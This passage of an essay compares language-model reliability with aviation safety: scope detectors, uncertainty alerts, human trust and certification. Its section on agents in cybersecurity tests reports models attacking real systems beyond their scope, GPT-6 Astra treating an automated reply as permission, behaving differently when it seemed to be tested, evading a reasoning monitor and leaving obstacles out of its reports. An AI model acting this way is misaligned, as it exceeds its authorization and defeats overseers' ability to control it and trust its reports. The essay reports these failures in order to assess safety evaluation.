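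Conformal prediction doesn't normally detect when the mix of questions has changed. Li and colleagues address this with a running score that starts at 1. Each rejection multiplies it by about 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each acceptance by about 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. If the gate rejects 5% of requests, the average factor is

0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.74 ≈ 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Suppose the operator starts the score just as banking customers begin using the travel assistant. Three rejections in a row would be enough to pass 100, because 6³ = 216, and the operator would know that the traffic no longer matched the calibration. A change that comes after a period of normal traffic takes longer to detect, because the many acceptances have pushed the score far below 1. After 100 normal requests with five rejections, for example, it would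 take 14 rejections in a row to pass 100. The method also detects only large changes. In the example with 200 out-of-scope requests among 10,000, the gate rejects about 6.8% of all requests, and at that rate the score tends to shrink.

### Features that people can interpret

The numbers in a model's hidden layer are hard for people to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-expresses them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often label these features. One might respond to text about company takeovers, for example. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a detector that records the ten strongest features in each layer, after discarding those that are common in all kinds of text. It learns from in-scope examples which features usually follow which from one layer to the next,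 and gives a high anomaly score to requests with unusual transitions.

The detector learns from in-scope examples alone, which is useful because a developer can't foresee every kind of out-of-scope request. Shaheen and Mendelson compared it with a strong existing method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on in-scope text and measures how much more probable this makes the text being checked. The table shows the share of in-scope texts each method wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the out-of-scope ones, using Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters.

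| In scope | Out of scope | Feature detector | Existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 3% | 0.2% |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 62% | 0.7% |
| One section of the news | Three other sections | 3% to 51% | 67% to 80% |
| Requests about music, books and films | Weather and restaurant bookings | 15% | 15% |
| 150 specific kinds of request | Anything else | 83% | 56% |

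The existing method is clearly better when the texts are very different, while the feature detector is better at telling news sections apart. Neither is usable for the 150 specific kinds of request, from banking to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the dictionary's features are coarser than the boundary, so requests inside and outside it activate mostly the same features. Using a larger model, with 9 billion parameters, reduced the detector's error from 83% to 48%, but the detector would still turn away almost half of the legitimate users.

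Some of the detector's errors arose because the boundary between topics was unclear. With business news in scope and technology news out of scope, the technology articles that most easily passed the detector were about the earnings and sales of companies such as Intel. With the scopes reversed, the business articles that passed were about software releases and wireless networks. A reader might well classify these articles as the detector did. Somebody has to decide where an article about Intel's profits belongs before even a better detector can classify it correctly. A developer can at least use the labelled features to see which topic caused the confusion.

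Both detectors do worst on the narrow distinctions that matter most for a specialised assistant, such as the difference between asking for a brake wear limit and asking to exceed it. The tests also used fairly small open models of at most 14 billion parameters. A company that rents a commercial model usually can't see its hidden layers, so it would have to run either detector on a separate open model.

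### Test agents on the live internet

An agent that leaves its scope can change other people's systems, which is more serious than a chatbot wasting a little computing time on an out-of-scope algebra question. The best evidence on whether agents stay in scope comes from cybersecurity tests, in which evaluators tell an agent to attack a simulated network and give it a list of what it may touch. These tests often run with the developers' safety filters off, so the results don't show how often an ordinary business agent would exceed its scope.

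In late July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on two such networks, 122 times in total. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its technical paper, which lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of them directed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm that resulted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos accounted for 17 of the 19 instances and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours.

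The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. According to OpenAI, the agents also had internet access so that they could download tools, but nobody had explicitly told them what else they could or could not use it for. AISI considers this gap a possible contributing cause. It is also unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

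Another incident looks more like a failure to recognise the boundary. The security company Irregular was testing OpenAI models against a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. The models had internet access by mistake and broke into the real site. An instruction to attack only the named company would not have prevented this, because both had that name. As with the aircraft that has modified landing gear, the models needed information that was missing from the request, such as a list of permitted network addresses.

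Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. A misconfiguration had left another company's test environment connected to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In both cases, the evaluators were wrong about where the test environment ended.

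### GPT-6 Astra and a boundary in writing

AISI then built a test in which everything was simulated, including the internet, and ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in it with the model's cybersecurity filters off. It counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install, on targets outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security reports that Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

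Small risks add up over an agent's steps, as they do over the claims in a long answer. If an agent takes 300 independent steps and has a 0.1% chance of leaving its scope at each one, it will do so at least once in about 26% of runs. Real steps aren't independent, but the example shows why a 99% refusal rate on single questions, which is excellent for a chatbot, is weak evidence that an agent will stay in scope for a whole job.

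AISI also rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on outside targets, so unclear wording can't explain all of its failures.

Astra's requests for permission are even stronger evidence that it had recognised the boundary. It often asked before attacking, which the two older models never did. This resembles an autopilot handing control to the crew, except that nobody was there to take over. An automated reply told the model to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model justified some of its actions by stating that the attack was harmless or that nothing prohibited it, so in at least some cases its reasoning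 addressed whether it was authorised and produced a justification for going ahead.

AISI's main reservation about the result is that the model may have noticed signs that the environment was simulated and behaved differently because of them. An attack on a simulated target has no victim, so the 29.2% may overstate what Astra would do on a real network. But the July incidents show that evaluators can connect an agent to the real internet by accident. An agent that keeps to its limits less strictly when its surroundings look like a test is dangerous if it mistakes a real network for a test.

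### Contradictory results for the same model

In OpenAI's own tests, the two models rank the other way round. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one internal test, OpenAI recreated a July incident in which its agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, Astra without its usual safeguards never exceeded its authority in this test, while Sol did in 48% of cases.

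Both results can be correct, because AISI's test gave Astra a different way to exceed its scope. OpenAI reconstructed an incident it already knew about, and it had good reason to correct that failure in the new model. Zero failures on that test is real progress on that kind of incident. AISI also drew on past incidents to design its test. It says a full assessment would have to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and that how to find them remains an open question.

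OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The second problem makes the first worse, since a user who gets an incomplete report may never find out that the agent did something unauthorised.

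The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety report, quotes the company as saying that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Its behaviour in a scope test may therefore differ more from its behaviour in use, so a good result is weaker evidence than it was for GPT-6 Astra.

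### Which remedy fits which failure

The remedy for the website with the same name as a fictional company is better information, such as the list of permitted addresses. The gap in AISI's July instructions calls for a complete description of what the agent may do with its internet access. Neither would have been enough for Astra, which had a written boundary and asked about it. In that case, an automated reply should not have been able to count as permission. A program outside the model could hold the action until a named person approved it, much as the airline's system refuses a refund until its own log contains an identity check.

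OpenAI used an even simpler barrier during development. It paused training for its most capable models and, according to Bloomberg, resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This works whether or not a model recognises the boundary, as long as the people who set it up are right about which systems are connected. But the model then can't do anything that requires the internet, which rules out many of the jobs companies want agents to do.

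## Whether people act correctly on a model's warnings

An uncertainty signal works only if someone notices it, understands it and acts correctly, whereas cutting off an agent's internet access works even if nobody is paying attention. Even trained crews with certified alerts sometimes fail at one of these steps.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

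The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were flying through cloud at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes. The measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected with its usual warning. One pilot immediately said that he had the controls, so the warning had worked up to that point.

He then raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. In less than a minute, it was outside its flight envelope. The airspeed displays were wrong for at most about a minute. The other pilot said that they had lost the speeds, but neither pilot called for the procedure for this failure. The computers had detected the disagreement between the airspeed readings, but the display showed no message identifying it. The crew saw only its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust control, in a list that kept changing.

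A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot at the controls selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up.

Then the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The warning depends on the measured angle of attack, which the computers treat as invalid when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurement became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. The warning therefore discouraged the correct action. But according to the BEA, it was almost certainly too late to recover by the time the 54-second warning ended, so this design flaw alone doesn't explain the crash.

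BEA gives several possible reasons why the crew didn't respond to the stall warning. The pilots had rarely heard it in training, and then only when they were expecting it. The display showed nothing to confirm the sound. Turbulence at high altitude can also set off the warning briefly when there is little danger, and crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss it as false.

As the crash shows, a correct alert isn't enough if the people who receive it don't understand it or don't believe it. But one accident doesn't show that alerts are useless. In the earlier cases of lost airspeed known to the industry, crews had stayed close to their flight path, although they had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure.

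It also exposed a common-mode failure on the human side. The safety case assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, but this crew failed to steady it, which also kept them from understanding what was wrong. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about a drug because they know little about it may also know too little to judge a warning about the answer.

### How many alerts would be real

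Pilots had some reason to doubt the stall warning. People who use a language model with an error detector would have more reason to doubt the detector's alerts, because most of them could be false.

Suppose the detector from the example of the page of medical advice, which catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct statements, checks 1,000 separate answers, 50 of them wrong:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
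|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged answers, or about 30%, are wrong. The detector misses ten errors, so a user who relies on unflagged answers will be wrong about 1.2% of the time, compared with 5% without the detector.

This is a good detector by current standards. With a single threshold, its AUROC is the average of the share of errors it catches and the share of correct answers it leaves alone:

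(0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on realistic factual questions and finds that most scores lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that used such a signal to withhold doubtful answers would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

The flags are still useful to someone who follows them up. By checking 135 answers instead of 1,000, a user could find 40 of the 50 errors. But that benefit depends on the share of flags the user actually checks, r. If checking always reveals an error, then

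errors that get through = 10 + 40 × (1 − r).

Ten errors get through if the user checks every flag (r = 1), and 30 get through if the user checks only half. Users have a reason to check fewer flags over time, since about seven in ten checks find no error. Hospital staff call this alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding after too many unnecessary alerts.

If a model becomes more accurate but the detector doesn't improve, people have less reason to believe each alert. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the same detector produces 8 real alerts and 99 false ones, so about 93% of its alerts are false. If 250 are wrong, about 27% are false.

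Developers can raise the threshold for flagging an answer, but then more errors pass unflagged. Another approach is to follow the FAA's guidance on alerting, under which conditions that the crew doesn't need to know about should not trigger an alert. The failure of one sensor among several, for example, may not need one. Similarly, a maintenance assistant could flag doubtful torque values but not a doubtful date in the history of the aircraft type. If a fifth of the 1,000 answers affect safety and the error rates are the same for them, the user gets 27 flags instead of 135. The share of flags that mark real errors stays at 30%, but all of those errors affect safety.

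### Judging an answer from its text

When a chatbot gives no alert, its users have only the text to go by. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people can judge a model's answers from the text alone in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). The 301 participants, all in the United States, each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They couldn't see the probabilities the model had assigned.

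The table shows how well the model's probabilities and people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The figures for people come from the 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Questions | AUROC, model | AUROC, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (a small version) | Short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

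The models had useful information about their own errors, but very little of it reached readers, whose estimates were only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at spotting errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Extra detail can therefore mislead a user who can't check the content.

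Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" paired with a low one. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using responses already collected, and the models are now old, but it suggests that people can use a truthful signal in plain words.

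However, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers more accurate in the multiple-choice experiments. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. Most of these participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A doctor or mechanic working in their own field might do better.

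Showing the model's confidence directly can also backfire. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people (1,161 in the main sample) answered questions, saw a language model's answer and then answered again. Some also saw how confident the model was.

| What people saw | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
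| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% |
| Model's answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% |

Both groups became more accurate, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 6 to about 15 percentage points among people who also saw the model's confidence, and from about 4 to 9 points among those who didn't. If a model is overconfident, displaying its confidence passes that overconfidence on to users. Developers would have to fix the model's calibration before showing users its confidence.

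### Phrases that express doubt

When a model expresses doubt in ordinary words, it can change what people do. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers included an expression of doubt, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

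The first-person version reduced people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often. They also gave more correct answers than people who saw no expression of doubt. Further analysis suggested that they accepted fewer, though still some, of the system's wrong answers. The impersonal version had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A small change in wording may therefore determine whether a warning works.

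But Kim and colleagues had assigned the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It could still help because the system was wrong half the time, and more suspicion of such a system is usually justified. The result would probably be different for a model that gave 50 wrong answers out of 1,000. If it expressed doubt about a random half of its answers, it would cast doubt on 475 correct ones and only 25 wrong ones.

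The experiment also let people act on their doubt. They could follow links or use any other source, and because the questions were yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong answer left only the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants had to rely on their own knowledge, and rejecting an answer left three others. These differences may explain why expressions of doubt improved people's answers in one study and not the other. A chatbot's warning is likely to be more useful if it comes with a next step, such as a link to the relevant page of the manual or advice to call a doctor.

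Everyday phrases also have no agreed scale. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how many people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening of the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

Each experiment had only about 25 participants, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" amounts to about four people and may be chance. The difference between "not sure" and "sure" is too large to be chance. People treated "not sure" almost as an instruction to ignore the answer. That is a mistake when the answer is right, as 36% of the hedged answers were in the test by Sadi and colleagues.

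### "AI can make mistakes"

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini display a permanent notice near the text box, typically warning that AI can make mistakes. This is true, but unlike an aviation alert, the notice looks the same whether the answer gives a correct dose or a fatal one, and it doesn't indicate what is wrong or what the user should do. In the example with 1,000 answers, it is equivalent to a detector that flags all of them when only 5% are wrong, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

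The notice is more like a limitation printed in the flight manual. Such information can be useful, and the FAA allows status messages for conditions that don't require an alert, as long as they don't interfere with alerts. A cockpit whose only warning was a permanent sign that instruments can fail would not meet the alerting rule, 14 CFR 25.1322.

A more detailed warning might work better. In an experiment with 500 US adults, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard notice with a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each card explained one risk and showed an example of a bad answer about health. Some versions covered risks specific to health, and some also explained how language models work. Afterwards, all participants read the same five health conversations with a chatbot and rated their trust in such systems.

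| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Standard notice (116 people) | Risk cards (384 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards clearly lowered trust, and those about health risks lowered it further. Explaining how the models work made no significant difference. None of the versions made people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Their confidence ratings fell slightly, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

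People who did better on two questions about AI reported more confidence in their decisions after seeing the cards. Those who did worse lost more trust and became no more confident. This is one of 15 exploratory comparisons, so it needs confirmation, but it is plausible because someone who already understands language models may be able to turn a general warning into a rule about when to use one.

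Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people relied on the right answers. Lower trust is an improvement only if it makes people reject more bad advice without rejecting too much good advice. The experiment also had no group that saw neither the notice nor the cards, so it doesn't show whether the notice has any effect. Even the best card describes errors in general, so users still have to work out whether a particular answer is wrong.

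### A standard set of alerts

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association for people who study how humans work with machines, has proposed guidelines for AI that are closer to the aviation rules. Its *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* recommends that AI systems in safety-critical work show their current mode, the reliability of their data and their confidence in each assessment. It also recommends noticeable and timely alerts when a person has to intervene or take over.

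These recommendations describe what alerts should achieve, but they don't define a vocabulary of levels, colours or wording. A standard would have to add one, so that an alert means the same thing in every product. For the maintenance assistant, it might look like this:

| Level | Condition | What the mechanic does |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The aircraft is on the list of modified aircraft, so the program has blocked the answer | Stops and gets the instructions for the modification |
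| Caution | The answer does not quote any line of the manual | Asks an engineer before continuing |
| Advisory | The model gave different answers when the program repeated the question | Compares the answer with the manual before signing |

A conventional program can check the conditions for the warning and the caution, so both can keep the same meaning when the developer replaces the model. The advisory, however, depends on how the model behaves. A new version's answers might conflict with each other less often but be wrong just as often, and the missing alerts would give mechanics false reassurance. HFES wants developers to retrain users after every software update. That would be a heavy burden for a product that changes every few weeks, so a standard should probably rely as much as possible on conditions that don't depend on the model.

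A standard would also have to specify where the alert appears. In one experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people compared SUV sizes using a search tool that could highlight individual low-confidence figures. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares signals attached to single words, to parts of the reasoning and to the whole answer. Highlighting a figure shows the user exactly what to check, but it can't mark something the answer leaves out, such as a question about a patient's age.

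Kim and colleagues recommend that policymakers allow a variety of approaches and that companies test their wording on users before release. People responded so differently to two similar expressions of doubt that it seems reasonable not to fix the exact words too early. There is less reason to hold off on fixing the warning levels and what each one requires the user to do.

HFES wants developers of safety-critical systems to test alerts of any kind with representative users in realistic conditions, including when those users are distracted or have stopped paying close attention. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX were not this realistic. For a language model, testers would have to give people a normal workload and count how many of the 40 flagged errors they correct and how many of the 95 correct answers that were falsely flagged they reject. The second count matters because a warning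 that makes a mechanic reject the correct torque value can also cause an accident.

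## Whether a regulator could accept the evidence

A developer could test a model's warnings with mechanics, measure how often the model leaves its scope, and still fail to get it approved. An aviation authority wants to know how severe each possible failure would be, how likely it is, and how the manufacturer arrived at those answers. Developers of language models have the most trouble with the last of these.

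### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The general safety rule for equipment on airliners is 14 CFR 25.1309. Europe has a parallel rule with the same number. According to Sassofia (2024), a training company, the main requirement is that a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single failure.

Regulators attach numerical limits to these words, expressed as averages per flight hour. Each severity level also determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop any software involved.

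| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | A significantly higher workload for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |

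The limit of one in a billion comes from old accident statistics. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk among them:

(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) / 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Manufacturers use calculations to show that they meet the limit. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation works for hardware that fails at random, but not for two copies of a language model, which make the same mistakes.

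The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which amended the US rule, deals largely with latent failures, which go unnoticed when they occur. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of a catastrophe caused by two failures if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. A fluent wrong answer is similarly hidden, and so is an error detector that has stopped catching errors, so nobody gets a warning if both occur together.

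The rule allows some flexibility. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to comply with it, and the FAA will consider others. Some equipment is exempt from the probability requirement. Evacuations vary so much that nobody can calculate the probabilities for some escape equipment and emergency lighting, so the FAA instead requires particular design features or specific reliability tests. For new kinds of technology, the FAA can also write special conditions, which are rules for a single design.

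A developer could cite the emergency lighting as a precedent, since nobody can list every question a language model will receive either. But the lighting serves one purpose, and an engineer can specify how bright it must be and for how long.

### Software without a failure rate

Software faults are systematic, so engineers can't include them in a failure-rate calculation. DO-178C, the standard that authorities accept for airborne software, instead specifies how developers must write and check it. Level A software must meet the most objectives, but the standard states that a level does not imply any failure rate, such as one failure in a billion hours.

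Suppose an autopilot is required to disconnect if its airspeed readings differ by more than a set amount. Developers link this requirement to part of the design, specific lines of code, and the tests that check them. Reviewers can also follow the links backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. At level A, developers must also show that their tests exercised every decision in the code, and that each condition within a decision can change that decision's outcome on its own.

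A language model meets very little of this. Nobody wrote requirements for most of what it does, and no identifiable group of its parameters is dedicated to finding a torque value in a manual. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help, because the code mostly repeats a few arithmetic operations over billions of parameters, and a single question about a wheel nut runs nearly all of it. A tester could quickly reach full coverage without learning whether the model's next answer will be right.

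*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that DO-178C and similar standards are insufficient for AI because data, not requirements, drive the development. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) argues that language models violate DO-178C's traceability requirement because they don't attribute their recommendations to a source. This confuses citing sources with the tracing DO-178C requires, which links requirements, code and tests. An autopilot can meet that requirement without citing a source for each action. An assistant that quoted the manual in every answer would be easier to check, but it would still lack those links.

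Traceability also has limits of its own. On the 737 MAX, MCAS moved the stabilizer as its requirements specified, and the requirements were dangerous.

Conventional code around a model, such as code that checks an aircraft's serial number, can go through the normal certification process. This is a large part of the appeal of runtime assurance.

### What testing alone can show

If nobody can trace a model's behaviour, a developer might try to prove its safety by testing. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

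(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Supporting a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires n to be 3 billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 82 years to accumulate that many, but the manufacturer needs the result before it sells the first aircraft. The limit for major failures requires 300,000 hours, or about 34 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

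Test questions for a language model cost much less than flight hours. A developer who wants to show an error rate below one in 10,000 needs 30,000 correct answers in a row. A computer can generate that many answers in a day, but this approach has several difficulties.

A model that only just meets the target, with a true error rate of exactly one in 10,000, has only a 5% chance of passing the test by answering all 30,000 questions correctly. A model ten times better would pass only about 74% of the time. The tester can plan in advance to tolerate one error, but then needs about 47,000 questions to establish the same bound.

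Someone also has to check each answer against the correct one. If that takes an engineer two minutes, 30,000 answers take 1,000 hours. An automatic marker is faster, but the one in AbstentionBench agreed with people only 88% of the time. That is too unreliable to establish an error rate of one in 10,000.

The questions must be independent, too. A developer could use a program to reword each of 1,000 questions 30 times. If the wording hardly affects the model's answers, the test provides little more evidence than the 1,000 original questions would, and the bound rises from 0.01% to nearly 0.3%.

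The test questions must also come from the declared domain, in the proportions in which mechanics ask them. Suppose 1% of questions concern aircraft with modified landing gear. A random sample of 30,000 then contains only about 300 of these, enough to show an error rate below 1% for that group. A developer can test such a group separately, but only if they know it exists.

An error rate of one in 10,000 may still be too high. An airline whose mechanics ask 200,000 questions a year would get about 20 wrong answers at that rate. If an engineer checks each answer and misses one error in ten, about two wrong answers a year will still reach the mechanics. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the mechanics do with the answers, which the test doesn't measure.

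### EASA's levels and its substitute for traceability

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the European Union, has been developing an approach to AI since before ChatGPT was released. It sorts AI systems into levels by how much a person hands over to them. EASA (2026) describes these levels in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific.

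| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user or any link to a decision | A program that sorts sensor data overnight |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | A maintenance assistant |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system that changes altitude while a pilot supervises |
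| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone without a pilot on duty |

Even a Level 1 assistant can contribute to a fatal accident by giving a wrong torque value, so the developer has to assess how much harm a failure could cause separately from the assistant's level.

EASA accepts that requirements can't fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. It wants evidence that the system works safely within a declared operational domain, including in abnormal conditions and unusual cases. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's newest concept paper, explains that EASA treats the operational domain and the ODD together as a "proxy" for traceability. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, and the ODD describes those for the AI component in finer detail. A developer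 can't show which rule produced an output, but can show that the system was designed and tested for the conditions in which the output arose. This gives an ODD a formal role in approval, much as Khlaaf proposed.

The rest of EASA's answer is what it calls learning assurance. Developers must show that the training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the model performs well on cases that were not in those data. They then verify the finished software and hardware separately. The usual diagram of aviation development is a V, with requirements down one side and checks up the other, and EASA adds a second V for the data.

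This suits a camera system that recognises runways. Its developer can count the training images by runway, weather and time of day. If there are no pictures of snow at dusk, the developer can take some or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain (ODD).

An airline that builds an assistant on a commercial language model is in a weaker position. The company that trained the model usually doesn't disclose the training text, and even a complete list would be hard to compare with an ODD for wheel maintenance. The airline can control only the manual, the instructions and the range of questions. Its case would have to rely more on performance tests, and the arithmetic limits what those tests can show.

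EASA also asks how an operator will detect declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Monitoring can begin before anyone relies on the system. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the concept paper allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions to collect evidence. Mechanics could send their questions to the assistant but keep working from the manual. At 500 questions a day, the airline would have its 30,000 questions after two months, all from the real domain and with each type as common as it is in practice, though engineers would still have to mark the answers.

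The paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities also warns that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. To answer that question, an applicant would need evidence that engineers still catch a bad answer after checking hundreds of good ones, because an engineer's signature on the work would not show this.

### What the draft rules cover

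EASA's guidance has gradually moved towards covering language models, but its draft rules still leave them out. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA listed generative AI among the techniques it planned to cover but limited that issue to conventional machine learning.

In November 2025, EASA published proposed rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act and should maintain aviation's current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of machine learning, supervised (from examples with known answers) and unsupervised (which finds patterns without them). EASA plans to extend it to generative AI later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) says the proposal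 encourages controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas.

These standards are general. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply them to individual fields of aviation, but it had not yet appeared when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the state of the rules on 10 September 2026. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

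Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper appeared on 3 June 2026. In its announcement, EASA (2026) mentions reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated facts and rules) and Level 3, but not language models. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the concept paper itself would allow developers to use models they did not train, such as language models, but only with strict limits on how critical the function is and after a careful evaluation of performance.

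According to the same account, EASA considers only AI built for specific jobs, and artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The paper evidently doesn't class today's language models as artificial general intelligence, so an applicant might get approval for one in a defined job, but could not ask EASA to approve it for anything a user might want. Issue 03 was a draft open for comment until 12 August, and concept papers are not binding.

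Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails. In Issue 03, EASA also proposes to give credit for a demonstrated improvement in overall safety by lowering the required assurance level one step. People who reject the autopilot standard should welcome this proposal. An assistant that prevented more maintenance errors than it caused might qualify for the credit. The credit would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would decide each case. The developer would also have to measure the errors prevented, which is hard if they are rare.

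The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap favours small steps, starting with applications where a failure would do little harm, and relies on existing aviation rules as far as possible. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because this obscures who is responsible for it. The FAA is therefore unlikely to support licensing a model the way a medical board licenses a doctor.

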